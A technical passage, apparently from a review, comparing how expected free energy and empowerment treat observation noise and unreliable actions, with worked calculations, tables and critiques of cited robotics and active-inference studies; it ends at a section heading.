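The agent that prefers picture B watches the television despite its 2 bits of ambiguity, because the television shows B a quarter of the time and the wall never does. When the state is known, the outcome-based version of expected free energy reduces to the expected log preference, so noise matters only through how likely it makes each picture.

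The flat preferences in the first two rows don't match in Champion and colleagues' sense, so the rows don't show that the state-based version avoids noise while the outcome-based version tolerates it. An agent that divided its time equally between the television and the wall would see picture A five times in eight and each of the others one time in eight. If the outcome-based agent prefers pictures in those proportions, its scores are 2.42 bits for the television and 0.68 for the wall, so it avoids the television too. Conversely, a flat preference over pictures matches a preference for always being in front of the television.

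Matching preferences can even reverse the usual pattern. Suppose the agent wants to face the television 90% of the time, which matches a preference of 32.5% for picture A and 22.5% for each of the others. The state-based scores are 2.15 bits for the television and 3.32 for the wall, so the state-based agent watches television. The outcome-based scores are 2.02 and 1.62, so the outcome-based agent looks at the wall, which always shows its favorite picture. Minimizing the state-based version therefore doesn't always minimize the outcome-based one, although Champion and colleagues remark that it will, because the first is an upper bound on the second. The example also shows that the choice between the two can change behavior, which they leave open in a revised version of their paper.

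The harm from noise is clearer when it hides something the agent doesn't know. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either cell and can use its foggy camera or a perfect one, with flat preferences throughout. Both cameras report "left" and "right" equally often, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit for each and can't offset the foggy camera's ambiguity. In both versions, the perfect camera scores zero and the foggy one scores 0.47 bits, which is exactly the information the fog destroys.

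However, low ambiguity doesn't guarantee useful information. The wall in the example has no ambiguity, but observing it reveals nothing. Da Costa and colleagues compare the effect of the ambiguity term to the streetlight effect, in which someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, where looking gives a clear answer. Starting there is sensible if the keys could be anywhere, but not if they probably fell in the dark.

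The noise itself does not attract the agent in any of these cases. An agent rewarded for surprisal would receive a reward of 2 bits each time it looked at this television and nothing for looking at the wall. But the example treats each picture as a noisy observation of an unchanging state. A designer could equally model the picture as a hidden state that changes at random and that the agent sees perfectly. The ambiguity would then be zero, and the randomness would enter through the risk.

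### Other meanings of "ambiguity"

In economics, a gamble involves risk if its odds are known and ambiguity if they are unknown. Both words have different meanings in expected free energy. The television's odds are known exactly, so an economist would call it risky, whereas in active inference it has 2 bits of ambiguity. The economist's ambiguity is closer to what active inference calls novelty. In active inference, even a completely predictable outcome can carry a lot of risk if it is far from what the agent prefers. *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* also calls ambiguity "expected inaccuracy" and risk "expected complexity".

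The terms have also confused researchers in the field. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people to collect apples by choosing between two paths, and recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography. The safe path always gave six apples. The risky path gave between zero and twelve, with good odds in one context and poor odds in the other. The context changed at random from trial to trial, and participants could give a ranger one apple to reveal it.

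An earlier draft of Zhang and colleagues' paper used "ambiguity" for uncertainty that sampling can reduce and "risk" for the variance inherent in the environment, much as an economist would. An eLife reviewer pointed out that the model's quantities were information gains about parameters and about states, usually called novelty and salience, and that risk and ambiguity come from a different decomposition of expected free energy. Zhang and colleagues then replaced "ambiguity" with "novelty" and "risk" with "variability", though the published introduction still refers in one place to "ambiguities and risks".

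The new terms create another problem, because Zhang and colleagues define variability as uncertainty inherent in a stable environment, yet their model includes a value for reducing it. The ranger instead reduces uncertainty about the context, which is a hidden state. For someone who knows the odds in both contexts, the payout of the risky path has an entropy of 2.20 bits before the ranger speaks and 1.74 bits afterward. The remaining 1.74 bits are the ambiguity in expected free energy, and asking the ranger cannot remove them.

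When participants didn't know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. Both paths paid six apples on average, so people showed no aversion to the noisier one. An outcome-based agent would do the same if its log preference rose in proportion to the number of apples. But this is weak evidence that people think like one, since they could also learn about the noisier path's payouts by taking it, and their curiosity may have offset a dislike of the noise.

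### A detour around a noisy room

Rangarajan and Rao (2026), in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, describe an agent that takes a longer route to avoid noise. The environment is a 9-by-9 grid divided by walls into five rooms. The agent starts in the top left and must reach a goal worth 100 points, and it loses some reward if it takes a longer route. Throughout the grid, its sensor reports the correct cell 90% of the time and a neighboring cell 10% of the time. For a cell with four open neighbors, this baseline noise has an entropy of 0.67 bits. The shortest route passes through the top right room, where Rangarajan and Rao added more noise.

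The agent plans with a successor representation, a table M(s,s′) of how often it can expect to visit each cell s′ after starting from s. It groups the cells into rooms by this measure and first plans a route from room to room. The value of a cell is a weighted sum of one-step expected free energies:

ν(s) = Σ M(s,s′) G(s′)

The agent took the short route when the top right room had only baseline noise. As Rangarajan and Rao raised the entropy of the room's observations, the agent became less likely to take that route, and past a threshold it took a longer one through two other rooms. The threshold depended on the rewards, the step penalties, the noise elsewhere and the discount rate, which sets the weight given to later steps. Rangarajan and Rao interpret the detour as a trade-off between uncertainty and reward that follows from minimizing expected free energy.

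This looks like the ambiguity term at work, but the printed equations don't produce it. The paper uses the outcome-based version, and the value formula evaluates G at one particular cell at a time. For a known cell, the predicted observations are just that cell's own noisy reports, so the risk is

D[ p(o|s′) ‖ p*(o) ] = −H(o|s′) − E[ log p*(o) ]

Adding the ambiguity, H(o|s′), cancels the first term and leaves only the expected log preference, as it did for the television. If the agent prefers to see the goal and has no preference among the other cells, mistaking one ordinary cell for another does not change this term, however often it happens, so a noisier room should make almost no difference under these formulas.

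Other parts of the paper conflict. According to the text, the expected free energy of each cell depends on the entropy of the observation noise as well as on reward, but an appendix gives the value function as the successor table multiplied by the preferences, with no ambiguity term. The planning rule also chooses the cell with the highest ν, although G is a cost that the agent should minimize. The simulation may therefore have used a quantity with a different sign or form from the one in the equations.

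The five-room experiment shows that this agent avoids a noisy room, but it does not yet show that the ambiguity term is the reason. At least three calculations could lead to the detour. The program may have subtracted the entropy of the noise directly from the reward, in which case ambiguity does explain the result. It may have evaluated G for an agent unsure of its position, so that noise reduced the information gain. Or the noise may have acted through the successor table, which the agent learns from its own estimates of its position. In a related maze with 80% noise, Rangarajan and Rao found that the groups of cells broke up and the agent sometimes got stuck at walls or went round in loops. Noise could therefore cause the detour simply by making the table inaccurate. Rerunning the experiment without the ambiguity term, and with a correct table supplied in advance, would separate these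 explanations.

### Why fixed Gaussian noise has no effect

In the five-room world, the noise at least varied from place to place. In many engineering models it doesn't. A linear Gaussian model, which is standard in control and tracking, assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, that the reading is a linear function of the state, and that Gaussian noise with a fixed variance is added to each. For a single sensor with noise variance R, the entropy of the reading given the state is

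H(o|s) = ½ log₂(2πeR)

The state doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so with R = 1 the ambiguity is 2.05 bits wherever the agent goes. Doubling the variance adds half a bit to every policy's score, so the ranking stays the same.

The information gain is constant too. If the agent's prediction of the sensor's noise-free value has variance P, a reading provides ½ log₂(1 + P/R) bits. In a linear system, an action shifts the mean of that prediction but doesn't change its variance, so P is the same for every course of action.

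Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, prove that the terms meant to drive exploration become constant in such systems. Minimizing expected free energy then reduces to KL control, which chooses actions to bring the predicted outcomes as close as possible to the preferred ones. It therefore does not make an agent explore in these systems, although Koudahl and colleagues observe that researchers generally assume it always does.

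The ambiguity is the same everywhere because the model is linear and its noise is fixed, not because of the bell-shaped curve itself. If fog makes the camera worse in one part of the corridor, R depends on the state and the ambiguity again differs between places. Ambiguity also varies by location in the food-source world of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, where an agent can see whether a source is full only when standing on it.

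### A robot that steers around its sensor

Noise can also appear to vary because of how an agent approximates its sensor. Kouw (2024), in *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors*, simulated a robot that has to travel across a plane from (0, −1) to (0, 1). A station exactly halfway between these points reports the robot's distance and angle. The robot's dynamics are linear with some noise, and the station's noise is tiny and the same everywhere. But distance and angle are not linear functions of position, and close to the station a small sideways step changes the angle greatly. A conventional controller planned a path straight over the station, lost track of the robot near it and missed the target.

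Exact beliefs about position are hard to calculate with such a sensor, so engineers approximate them with Gaussians. The simplest method, a first-order Taylor approximation, replaces the curved sensor function with a straight line at the robot's estimated position. The model is then linear with fixed noise, so its ambiguity is constant. A second-order approximation also accounts for the curvature, by treating the line's error as additional noise that grows with both the curvature and the robot's uncertainty about its position.

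The additional variance for the distance reading alone is V²/(2r²), where V is the variance of the robot's position in each direction and r is its distance from the station. Suppose V is 0.01, so that the robot knows its position to within about 0.1. The additional variance is then 0.00005 at a distance of 1 and 0.005 at a distance of 0.1. The variance of the sensor's real noise is only 0.000001. Moving from a distance of 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the ambiguity of the distance reading by 3.3 bits, although the sensor is equally precise at both distances.

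Ambiguity can't be constant in general under the unscented transform, although Kouw also states that it is. This method passes a few sample points through the sensor function instead of using its derivatives. Take a sensor that reports the square of the state plus noise, and a belief with mean 0 and variance 1. The usual sample points are 0 and ±√3, and their squares are 0, 3 and 3. With the standard weights, these squares have a variance of 2, and a linear fit to the state explains none of it. The transform adds this variance to the sensor noise, as the second-order method does, and the amount added changes if the sensor function's curvature changes with the state.

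Kouw compared three agents over 100 simulated runs of 30 steps. The first used the first-order approximation with both risk and ambiguity, the second used the second-order approximation with both terms, and the third used the second-order approximation with risk alone. The second and third agents differ only in the ambiguity term, so comparing them is a cleaner test of ambiguity than the five-room experiment.

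All three agents avoided the station, including those with constant ambiguity or none. Their preferences concern observations, and the predicted angles spread so widely near the station that they match the desired reading poorly, which raises the risk. The agent with varying ambiguity kept further away, swinging out to 1.5 units to the side on average, while the other two turned at 1.0. Its average path was also the smoothest, because the other two lost track of the robot in some runs.

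The ambiguity term changed where the robot went and apparently helped it navigate, but it reflected the error in the agent's own approximation rather than observation noise in the sense of p(o|s). The station's true noise is the same everywhere, so an exact calculation would give a constant ambiguity. The penalty is still useful for a robot that relies on the approximation, because its position estimates really do get worse near the station. A robot that could calculate its beliefs exactly would have no such reason to keep its distance. It might even approach the station on purpose, because the angle changes sharply with position there and so would help it locate itself very precisely.

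## Unreliable actions and the channel capacity that empowerment measures

Empowerment falls whenever something makes it harder to infer from an observation which action the agent took, whether the cause is a foggy camera, a slipping wheel or another robot in the way. Unlike expected free energy, it has no separate term for noise in the observations.

### Varied outcomes and reliable outcomes

By the definition of mutual information, empowerment is a difference between two entropies:

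Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(O′|s) − H(O′|A,s) ]

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the next observation before the agent picks an action from p(a), and it is large when the agent can reach many different outcomes. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and it is small when actions work reliably. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first term as favoring a diverse set of reachable states and the second as favoring actions with predictable outcomes.

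Randomness that the agent doesn't control adds to both the entropy of outcomes and their entropy given the agent's action, so it cancels when the second is subtracted from the first. If a television shows one of four pictures at random whatever the agent does, both entropies are 2 bits and empowerment is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) likewise stresses that empowerment measures the effects of intentional control, not the variety that randomness produces.

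To see how much misfires reduce empowerment, we can give the corridor robot two new commands, "go left" and "go right". Each has the same chance of misfiring and sending the robot to the other cell, and for now the camera is perfect. By symmetry, the best distribution over the commands is 50/50.

| Misfire probability | Entropy before the command is known (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
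|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Empowerment rises again once the robot goes the wrong way more than half the time. A robot that goes the wrong way 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of empowerment, and one that always goes the wrong way has one bit, because each of its two commands always moves it in the same direction, even though that direction is the opposite of the one commanded.

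Empowerment falls steeply even at low error rates. With 10% misfires, the robot still ends up in the intended cell nine times in ten, yet it loses almost half its empowerment. This is partly because channel capacity describes what codes can achieve over many repetitions, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. Over a thousand moves, someone watching the camera could receive up to about 530 bits from the robot almost without error, if the robot built enough redundancy into its commands. A robot that moves only once can't use such a code. If all that matters is where it ends up, 90% reliability may be much more useful than the figure of 0.53 bits suggests.

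### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When the actions are not symmetric, the best distribution over them is usually uneven. The standard way to find it is an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972:

1. Start with a distribution that gives every action some probability, usually the same for each.
2. Average over the actions to get the overall distribution of observations, p(o).
3. For each action, calculate d(a) = D[ p(o|a) ‖ p(o) ], the divergence between the observations that follow this action and the overall distribution.
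4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the results so that they add up to one, and go back to step 2.

The average of d(a), weighted by the current probabilities, is the estimate of empowerment. The algorithm stops when this estimate hardly changes from one pass to the next. Each pass shifts probability from actions whose results resemble the average to actions whose results stand out. Salge and colleagues note that an action with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. They write the update with powers of e but logarithms to base 2. The bases should match, or each step will be larger than in the standard algorithm.

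The robot's original slipping wheel is a good test case because "stay" always works and "cross" works only 80% of the time. With a perfect camera, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Pass | Probability of "cross" | d(stay) | d(cross) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.737 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.456 | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 0.630 | 0.604 | 0.618 |
| Limit | 0.436 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

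The unreliable command ends up with less than half the probability. The true capacity always lies between the estimate and the largest d(a), so three passes determine it to within about 0.01 bits.

In the limit, both commands are equally far from the overall distribution. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) interprets this geometrically. It treats the distribution over outcomes from each way of acting as a point in space, and empowerment is the radius of the region that these points span. Noise makes the distributions more alike, which pulls the points together and shrinks the radius.

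The maximization is needed because giving all actions equal probability can understate how many distinct options an agent has. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) shows this with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Equal probabilities give only 0.08 bits, whereas the maximum is 1 bit, which corresponds to the agent's two options. The problem gets worse with longer plans. In one state of a small example, the agent has two distinct options, but most long sequences end in a trap. With equal probabilities, the measured number of options falls from 2 for one-step plans to 1.14 for five-step plans, whereas the maximized number stays at 2.

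Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, and in *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv attribute its usual shortfall to noise and redundancy. Redundancy arises when different action sequences have the same result, as when going north and then west leads to the same place as going west and then north. Both reduce empowerment in a simulated taxi that Jung and colleagues tested. The taxi has six actions, so there are 216 three-step sequences, and its moves have a 20% chance of going in a random direction. In the states they plotted, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to about 5 to 16 perfectly distinct outcomes.

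A little noise can also make an agent's options more sensible. Anthony and colleagues limited an agent in a grid of rooms to four sequences of four steps each, chosen to preserve as much empowerment as possible. Without noise, some of the sequences ended close together, because neighboring cells count as different outcomes just as distant ones do. When each action had a 5% chance of being random, the agent chose end points that were well apart, so that a random action was unlikely to make one sequence end where another was meant to. Some sequences used a step to push against a wall.

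### Sensors and motors in one channel

Between the action and the observation lies the state, and the channel adds up all the ways of passing through it:

p(o′|s,a) = Σ p(o′|s′) p(s′|s,a)

The sum runs over the next states s′. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm uses only the left-hand side, which does not show whether the noise came from the sensors or the actuators.

Suppose "go left" and "go right" misfire 10% of the time and the camera also reports the wrong cell 10% of the time. The camera reports the intended cell if both work (81%) or both fail (1%), so the combined error rate is 18% and empowerment is 0.32 bits. Empowerment would be the same with a perfect camera and 18% misfires, or with perfect motors and an 18% camera error. For the slipping wheel, the foggy camera lowers empowerment from 0.62 bits to 0.33. A designer therefore can't tell from a single empowerment value whether to fix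 the camera or the wheel.

Comparing two empowerment values can separate the effect of noisy observations from that of unreliable actions. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, distinguish "observation empowerment", the agent's influence on its observations, from "state empowerment", its influence on the true state. The robot with two 10% faults has 0.53 bits of state empowerment and 0.32 bits of observation empowerment, and the camera causes the difference. Calculating state empowerment requires access to the true state, which is normally possible only in a simulator. Many papers nevertheless define empowerment over states, as Ji and colleagues do, so observation noise does not affect it.

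Comparing plans of different lengths also distinguishes unreliable actions from noisy observations. Suppose a robot has two commands, "stay" and "cross", each of which has the other's effect 10% of the time. If it plans five steps in advance, these errors accumulate and it ends up in the wrong cell 34% of the time. Its empowerment falls from 0.53 bits for one step to 0.08 for five. If instead the motors are perfect and the camera is wrong 10% of the time, only the final reading matters, so empowerment is 0.53 bits however long the plan is. Unreliable actuators therefore reduce empowerment more when plans are long, at least if the robot can't correct its course along the way.

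The 2026 paper *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* tested the effect of actuator noise in simulation. It gave an agent in a ring-shaped world a skill that reduced slipping, and the agent's median two-step empowerment rose with every level of the skill. In another test, empowerment collapsed as noise increased and repairs became more expensive. But the set of states in which the agent could keep itself safe shrank at the same time, so the first test is better evidence about noise alone.

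### Why continuous empowerment needs noise

A motor can usually run at any speed within a range, and a distance sensor can return any number. The simplest model of such a system has one action and one reading, o = g·a + z. The gain g is how strongly the action affects the reading, and z is Gaussian noise with variance N. If the average squared action can't exceed a power limit P, the best distribution over actions is also Gaussian, and

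Empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N)

The reading's variance is g²P + N before the action is known and N afterward. The difference between two Gaussian entropies is half the logarithm of the ratio of their variances, which gives the formula.

With a gain and power of 1, empowerment is 0.5 bits at a noise variance of 1, 3.33 bits at a variance of 0.01 and 9.97 bits at a variance of one millionth. As the noise goes to zero, empowerment grows without bound, because a noiseless sensor could recover every digit of a number the agent encoded in its action. Removing the power limit also makes empowerment infinite, because the agent could space its actions so far apart that the noise no longer mattered.

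In a deterministic simulation, as Salge and colleagues explain, nearly every sequence of actions ends at a slightly different number, so empowerment is close to the logarithm of the number of sequences everywhere and can't be used to distinguish good states from bad. Jung and colleagues add a small amount of Gaussian noise, which they interpret as limited resolution in the actions or the sensors. Rounding the readings also works, but it can create differences that aren't real. Suppose an agent can move 0.2 in either direction along a line and its readings are rounded to whole numbers. It can reach two different readings from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, so it appears more empowered at 1.5 although the line is the same everywhere.

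With several motors and sensors, the gain becomes a matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent channels, each with its own gain. The agent divides its power among them by "water-filling". It starts with the channel that has the highest gain relative to its noise, and when the return on extra power there falls to that of the next-best channel, it begins to share power between the two. Each channel contributes according to the formula above, in which the gain must be squared, although Salge and colleagues omit the square.

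The amount of added noise can change which states have the most empowerment, unless the noise is small compared with the range of outcomes. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, argues that it doesn't affect the ranking, because the entropy of the noise is the same in every state and subtracting it leaves the order unchanged. But the noise also affects the first entropy, the one that the noise entropy is subtracted from, and the argument doesn't account for this.

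More noise can reverse the ranking, because it favors a single strong effect over several weaker, independent ones. For example, the robot might influence one reading with a gain of 2 in one place, and two separate readings with a gain of 1 each in another. When the power is a hundred times the noise variance, the first place offers 4.32 bits and the second 5.67. When the power equals the noise variance, the first offers 1.16 bits and the second 0.58.

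Salge and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, their empowerment-maximizing controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it. With a stronger motor, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. The formula depends only on the ratio of power to noise, so reducing the noise would have the same effect as strengthening the motor.

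The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. Noise that enters with the motor command is amplified by the gain along with the command. If the command has a power of 1, the actuator noise has a variance of 0.1 and the sensor is perfect, the robot's empowerment is 1.73 bits whether the gain is 1 or 10, so no state has more empowerment than another. With perfect motors and sensor noise with a variance of 1, its empowerment is 0.5 bits at a gain of 1 and 3.33 bits at a gain of 10. This is why Tiomkin and colleagues consider it essential to include observation noise when comparing states. Sensor noise and actuator noise can produce very different maps of empowerment, although you can't tell from a single value which kind of noise affected it.

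Another problem is that empowerment measures, in bits, how many outcomes an agent can tell apart, not how much the differences between them matter. Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, a state can have unlimited empowerment while giving the agent almost no ability to adapt to a new reward. For example, an agent with extremely precise sensors could have enormous empowerment even if it could only affect a region smaller than a grain of sand.

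### Three televisions

An empowerment-maximizing agent responds to a television in one of three ways, depending on how the television is connected to its actions and sensors.

In the simplest case, the television has its own sensor. The robot's two commands work perfectly, one camera reports the robot's cell, and a second camera shows one of four pictures at random. Adding the second camera raises the entropy of the observations from 1 bit to 3 and their entropy given the command from 0 bits to 2, so empowerment remains 1 bit. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv obtained a similar result with a box in a grid world. When the agent could not push the box, adding a sensor for the box's position left empowerment unchanged in every cell.

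This immunity requires the static to be independent of both the agent's actions and its other readings. If the same interference also corrupted the first camera, the robot could use the second camera to subtract it from the first camera's picture and would gain empowerment. The immunity also requires an exact calculation. If there are many possible pictures and the agent tries each action only a few times, every observation will be new, and every action will seem to have a different result. Salge and colleagues warn that when samples are this sparse, the empowerment estimate can reach its maximum in every state.

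A television that blocks the camera does lower empowerment. Suppose static covers the view half the time. If the robot can recognize the static, it loses half its readings and its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.5 bits. If the static looks like a normal picture of either cell with equal chance, a quarter of all readings are wrong and empowerment falls to 0.19 bits. An agent that maximizes empowerment would choose a position with a clear view.

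The third television has a button. The screen shows picture A until the robot presses the button, which replaces A with a random choice of A, B, C or D, so pressing changes the picture three times in four. This is the same channel as a wheel that slips on a quarter of its crossings, because seeing B, C or D shows only that the robot pressed the button. The button raises the robot's empowerment over the picture from zero to 0.56 bits, the maximum, which is reached when the robot presses it 43% of the time.

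A random television can therefore still give the robot some empowerment, because the robot can influence whether the picture changes even though it can't choose which picture appears. The button gives more empowerment when the television is more random. It gives 0.32 bits with two possible pictures and 0.96 bits with a hundred, because the new picture is less likely to match the old one by chance. The value never exceeds 1 bit, since the robot has only two options. Klyubin and colleagues group all action sequences that lead to the same distribution of observations into one "meta-action". By that reasoning, a second button that chose at random from the same four pictures would add no empowerment.

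How much the button adds to empowerment depends on what else the robot can do. Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives an effective number of options, which is 1.47 with the button and 1 without it. When two sets of options lead to outcomes that never overlap, their effective numbers add up. If the robot can also move reliably to another cell, the button raises its options from 2 to 2.47 and its empowerment from 1 bit to 1.31. An ordinary light switch would add a whole option, so it would be more attractive than any random button. If the robot carries the button as a remote control and its other outcomes remain distinct, it gains the same 0.47 options everywhere, so the ranking of places doesn't change.

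Even when the button is fixed in one place, empowerment rewards the robot for being near it but not for pressing it. The robot may stand next to the television without ever changing the picture, so it is not trapped in the way curious agents are.

### A neighbor that moves at random

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) tested how an empowerment-maximizing agent responds to noise that occurs only in some places. The noise came from another agent, whose random movements could knock the first agent off course and so hide the effects of its actions, much as the second television does.

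Their earlier fast method for calculating Gaussian empowerment assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, so it couldn't represent a noisy neighbor. The new method estimates the noise separately for each state. It simulates many action sequences from that state, records the actions and the final sensor readings, and calculates the covariance of every pair of these variables. It uses the covariances to find the best linear prediction of the readings from the actions, and treats the prediction error as noise. It then rotates and rescales the readings so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, and applies the Gaussian formula with water-filling.

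The agents were discs with a radius of 0.15 meters on an open plane. At each step, an agent could turn by up to 45 degrees either way and then accelerated at a fixed rate in the direction it faced. Friction removed 5% of its speed at every step, and agents that collided bounced apart. The first agent started at various points in a square, heading northeast at 0.03 meters per second. The second was always in the northeastern part of the square, and Salge and colleagues compared three versions of it:

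- The unpredictable agent headed southwest at first but chose a random turn at every step.
- The predictable agent moved southwest in a straight line, and the first agent's model included this.
- The immovable agent stayed where it was, like a fixed obstacle.

For each starting point, they calculated the first agent's empowerment over four steps. With five possible turns at each step, there were 5⁴ = 625 action sequences. They simulated each sequence 10 times, for 6,250 samples, and recorded the agent's final position and velocity. The 10 repetitions differed only when the second agent was unpredictable. They also recorded the share of sequences that led to a collision.

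Empowerment was the same at all positions where the agents couldn't meet within four steps. It fell substantially where the first agent might hit the unpredictable agent. The drop was much smaller with the predictable or immovable agent, although collisions still occurred and could block the way to some places. Salge and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from the other agent's unpredictability, not from the collision itself.

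Collisions could even increase empowerment. When the two agents overlapped at the start, they pushed each other apart, and the extra speed let the first agent reach more places. This advantage was smaller with the unpredictable agent, because the first agent could predict less accurately where the push would send it.

Salge and colleagues then let the first agent act on its empowerment. At each step it considered five turns and chose the one leading to the state with the highest four-step empowerment. From a range of nearby starting points, most of its paths ended in a collision with the predictable agent, but only three collided with the unpredictable one. An agent rewarded for surprise would have had an incentive to approach the unpredictable agent, since it was the only thing on the plane that its model could not predict.

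The noise in this experiment is actuator noise in the broad sense, because the sensors are perfect and the neighbor adds randomness to how the state changes. A sensor that became unreliable near the neighbor could have had the same effect on empowerment.

However, some of what the method counts as noise isn't random. When the neighbor was predictable or immovable, each sequence of actions had only one possible result, and the paper describes no added sensor noise. The "noise" in those cases must be the error of the linear prediction, which can't capture the curve of a turn or the sudden change of direction in a bounce. An exact calculation for the 625 sequences would have given 9.3 bits wherever they all ended differently. Like Kouw's robot, which steered around its sensor, this agent responded partly to the limits of its approximation. That makes the small drop near the immovable agent hard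 to interpret. The contrast between the predictable and unpredictable agents is more convincing, because only the neighbor's choice of turns differed.

The agent did not avoid hitting a neighbor whose movements it could predict, so the result does not mean that empowerment produces safe navigation. Salge and colleagues say the agent would have avoided all collisions if colliding had slowed it down or broken its motors, and that a designer could deliberately build such damage into its model. They accept that dedicated algorithms would be better at avoiding obstacles. Predictability also depends on the agent's model, so an agent that learned how its neighbor moves would have less reason to stay away.

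*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian method to groups in which every agent maximizes its own empowerment. Each agent treats the others' actions as interference added to its sensor noise. The agents adjust their distributions over actions in turn until none can gain by changing its own. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, this produced two groups heading in opposite directions, whereas the standard model of flocking leads to a single shared heading. The method calculates interference from what the others could do with their available power rather than what they actually do. A strong neighbor therefore lowers an agent's empowerment even if it always moves in a straight line, whereas the predictable neighbor in the 2013 work moved that way and barely lowered the agent's empowerment.

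## Unreliable actions under expected free energy, where the two objectives disagree

An unreliable wheel and a noisy camera can reduce a robot's empowerment by the same amount. The two faults affect expected free energy differently, and an agent that minimizes it may reach a lower value with a slightly unreliable wheel than with a perfect one.

### How a misfire changes the score

Ambiguity measures only how well the camera shows where the robot is. A misfire therefore affects ambiguity only if it sends the robot somewhere it sees better or worse. If the camera is equally good everywhere, ambiguity is the same whether the wheel never slips or slips half the time.

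Actuator noise enters through the risk instead, which splits into two parts for states as it does for observations:

D[ q(s|π) ‖ p*(s) ] = −H(s|π) − E[ log p*(s) ]

where s is the state that follows the action. Randomness in the result raises the entropy H(s|π), which lowers the risk. It also makes unwanted states more likely, which raises the penalty in the second term. The preferences determine which effect is larger.

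Suppose the robot has a perfect camera, so the ambiguity is zero and the expected free energy equals the risk. The robot places 90% of its preference on the right cell and orders a move there. If the command misfires, it ends up in the left cell. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 99% of the preference on the right cell.

| Misfire rate | Entropy (bits) | Penalty, 90/10 (bits) | Risk, 90/10 (bits) | Risk, 99/1 (bits) |
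|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 2.33 |

These figures are calculated from the definition, not simulated. The risk is zero when the misfire rate equals the share of preference on the left cell, because the prediction then matches the preferences. With 90/10 preferences, the robot therefore scores better with a wheel that misfires 10% of the time than with a perfect one. A wheel that misfires about 26% of the time scores the same as a perfect wheel, although it gives the robot only 0.17 bits of empowerment instead of 1.

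Whether this is a mistake depends on what the preferences mean. Misfires are a legitimate way to get the robot into the left cell if the designer wants it there one time in ten, but the robot has no reason to value them if the designer only meant that right is better than left. An agent that maximized the expected log preference, without the entropy term, would always choose the more reliable wheel.

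The softmax rule also adds variety by making the robot's choices random. Under the simplest form of the rule, a robot with a perfect wheel orders "right" 90% of the time and "left" 10%, so it already visits the cells exactly as often as it prefers. With 10% misfires, it orders "right" 85% of the time and ends up on the right only 78% of the time. Expected free energy scores each policy separately, so it doesn't account for the randomness the softmax rule adds afterward. The effect on the choice of equipment is small in any case. If the robot could use either wheel to move right, it would pick the faulty one 53% of the time.

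The same error rate in the camera makes the score worse. Suppose the robot wants the camera to report "right" 90% of the time. With perfect equipment, ordering a move to the right has an expected free energy of 0.15 bits. A wheel that misfires 10% of the time lowers this to zero, while a camera that errs 10% of the time raises it to 0.47. The robot predicts the same reports with either fault, so the risk is zero in both cases, and the 0.47 bits come from the camera's ambiguity. Empowerment is 0.53 bits with either fault.

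*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that when observations are random, active inference favors actions that make outcomes less variable. Here, that holds for the camera's errors but not the wheel's.

### Entropy is not control

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) argues that the entropy in the risk makes these agents explore. It compares two families of objectives. An "evidence" objective makes preferred outcomes as likely as possible, whereas a "divergence" objective matches the whole predicted distribution to the preferred one. The divergence objective is equivalent to the evidence objective plus a reward for the entropy of the predicted future. When hidden states produce the observations, part of that entropy is information about the states, so an agent that seeks entropy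 also seeks information.

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes divergence objectives as implicitly maximizing "some sort of future empowerment", because they keep the future as varied as possible. But the agent doesn't necessarily control that variation. For example, a wheel that misfires half the time gives the robot 1 bit of entropy over the two cells but zero empowerment.

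The two objectives disagree most when the agent has no preferences. Friston and colleagues note that when there is no ambiguity and preferences are uninformative, expected free energy reduces to the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs about the state. In the corridor with a perfect camera and flat preferences, a perfect wheel has an expected free energy of 1 bit and a completely unreliable one has zero, the best possible score. Empowerment ranks the perfect wheel higher.

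### When a misfire could be disastrous

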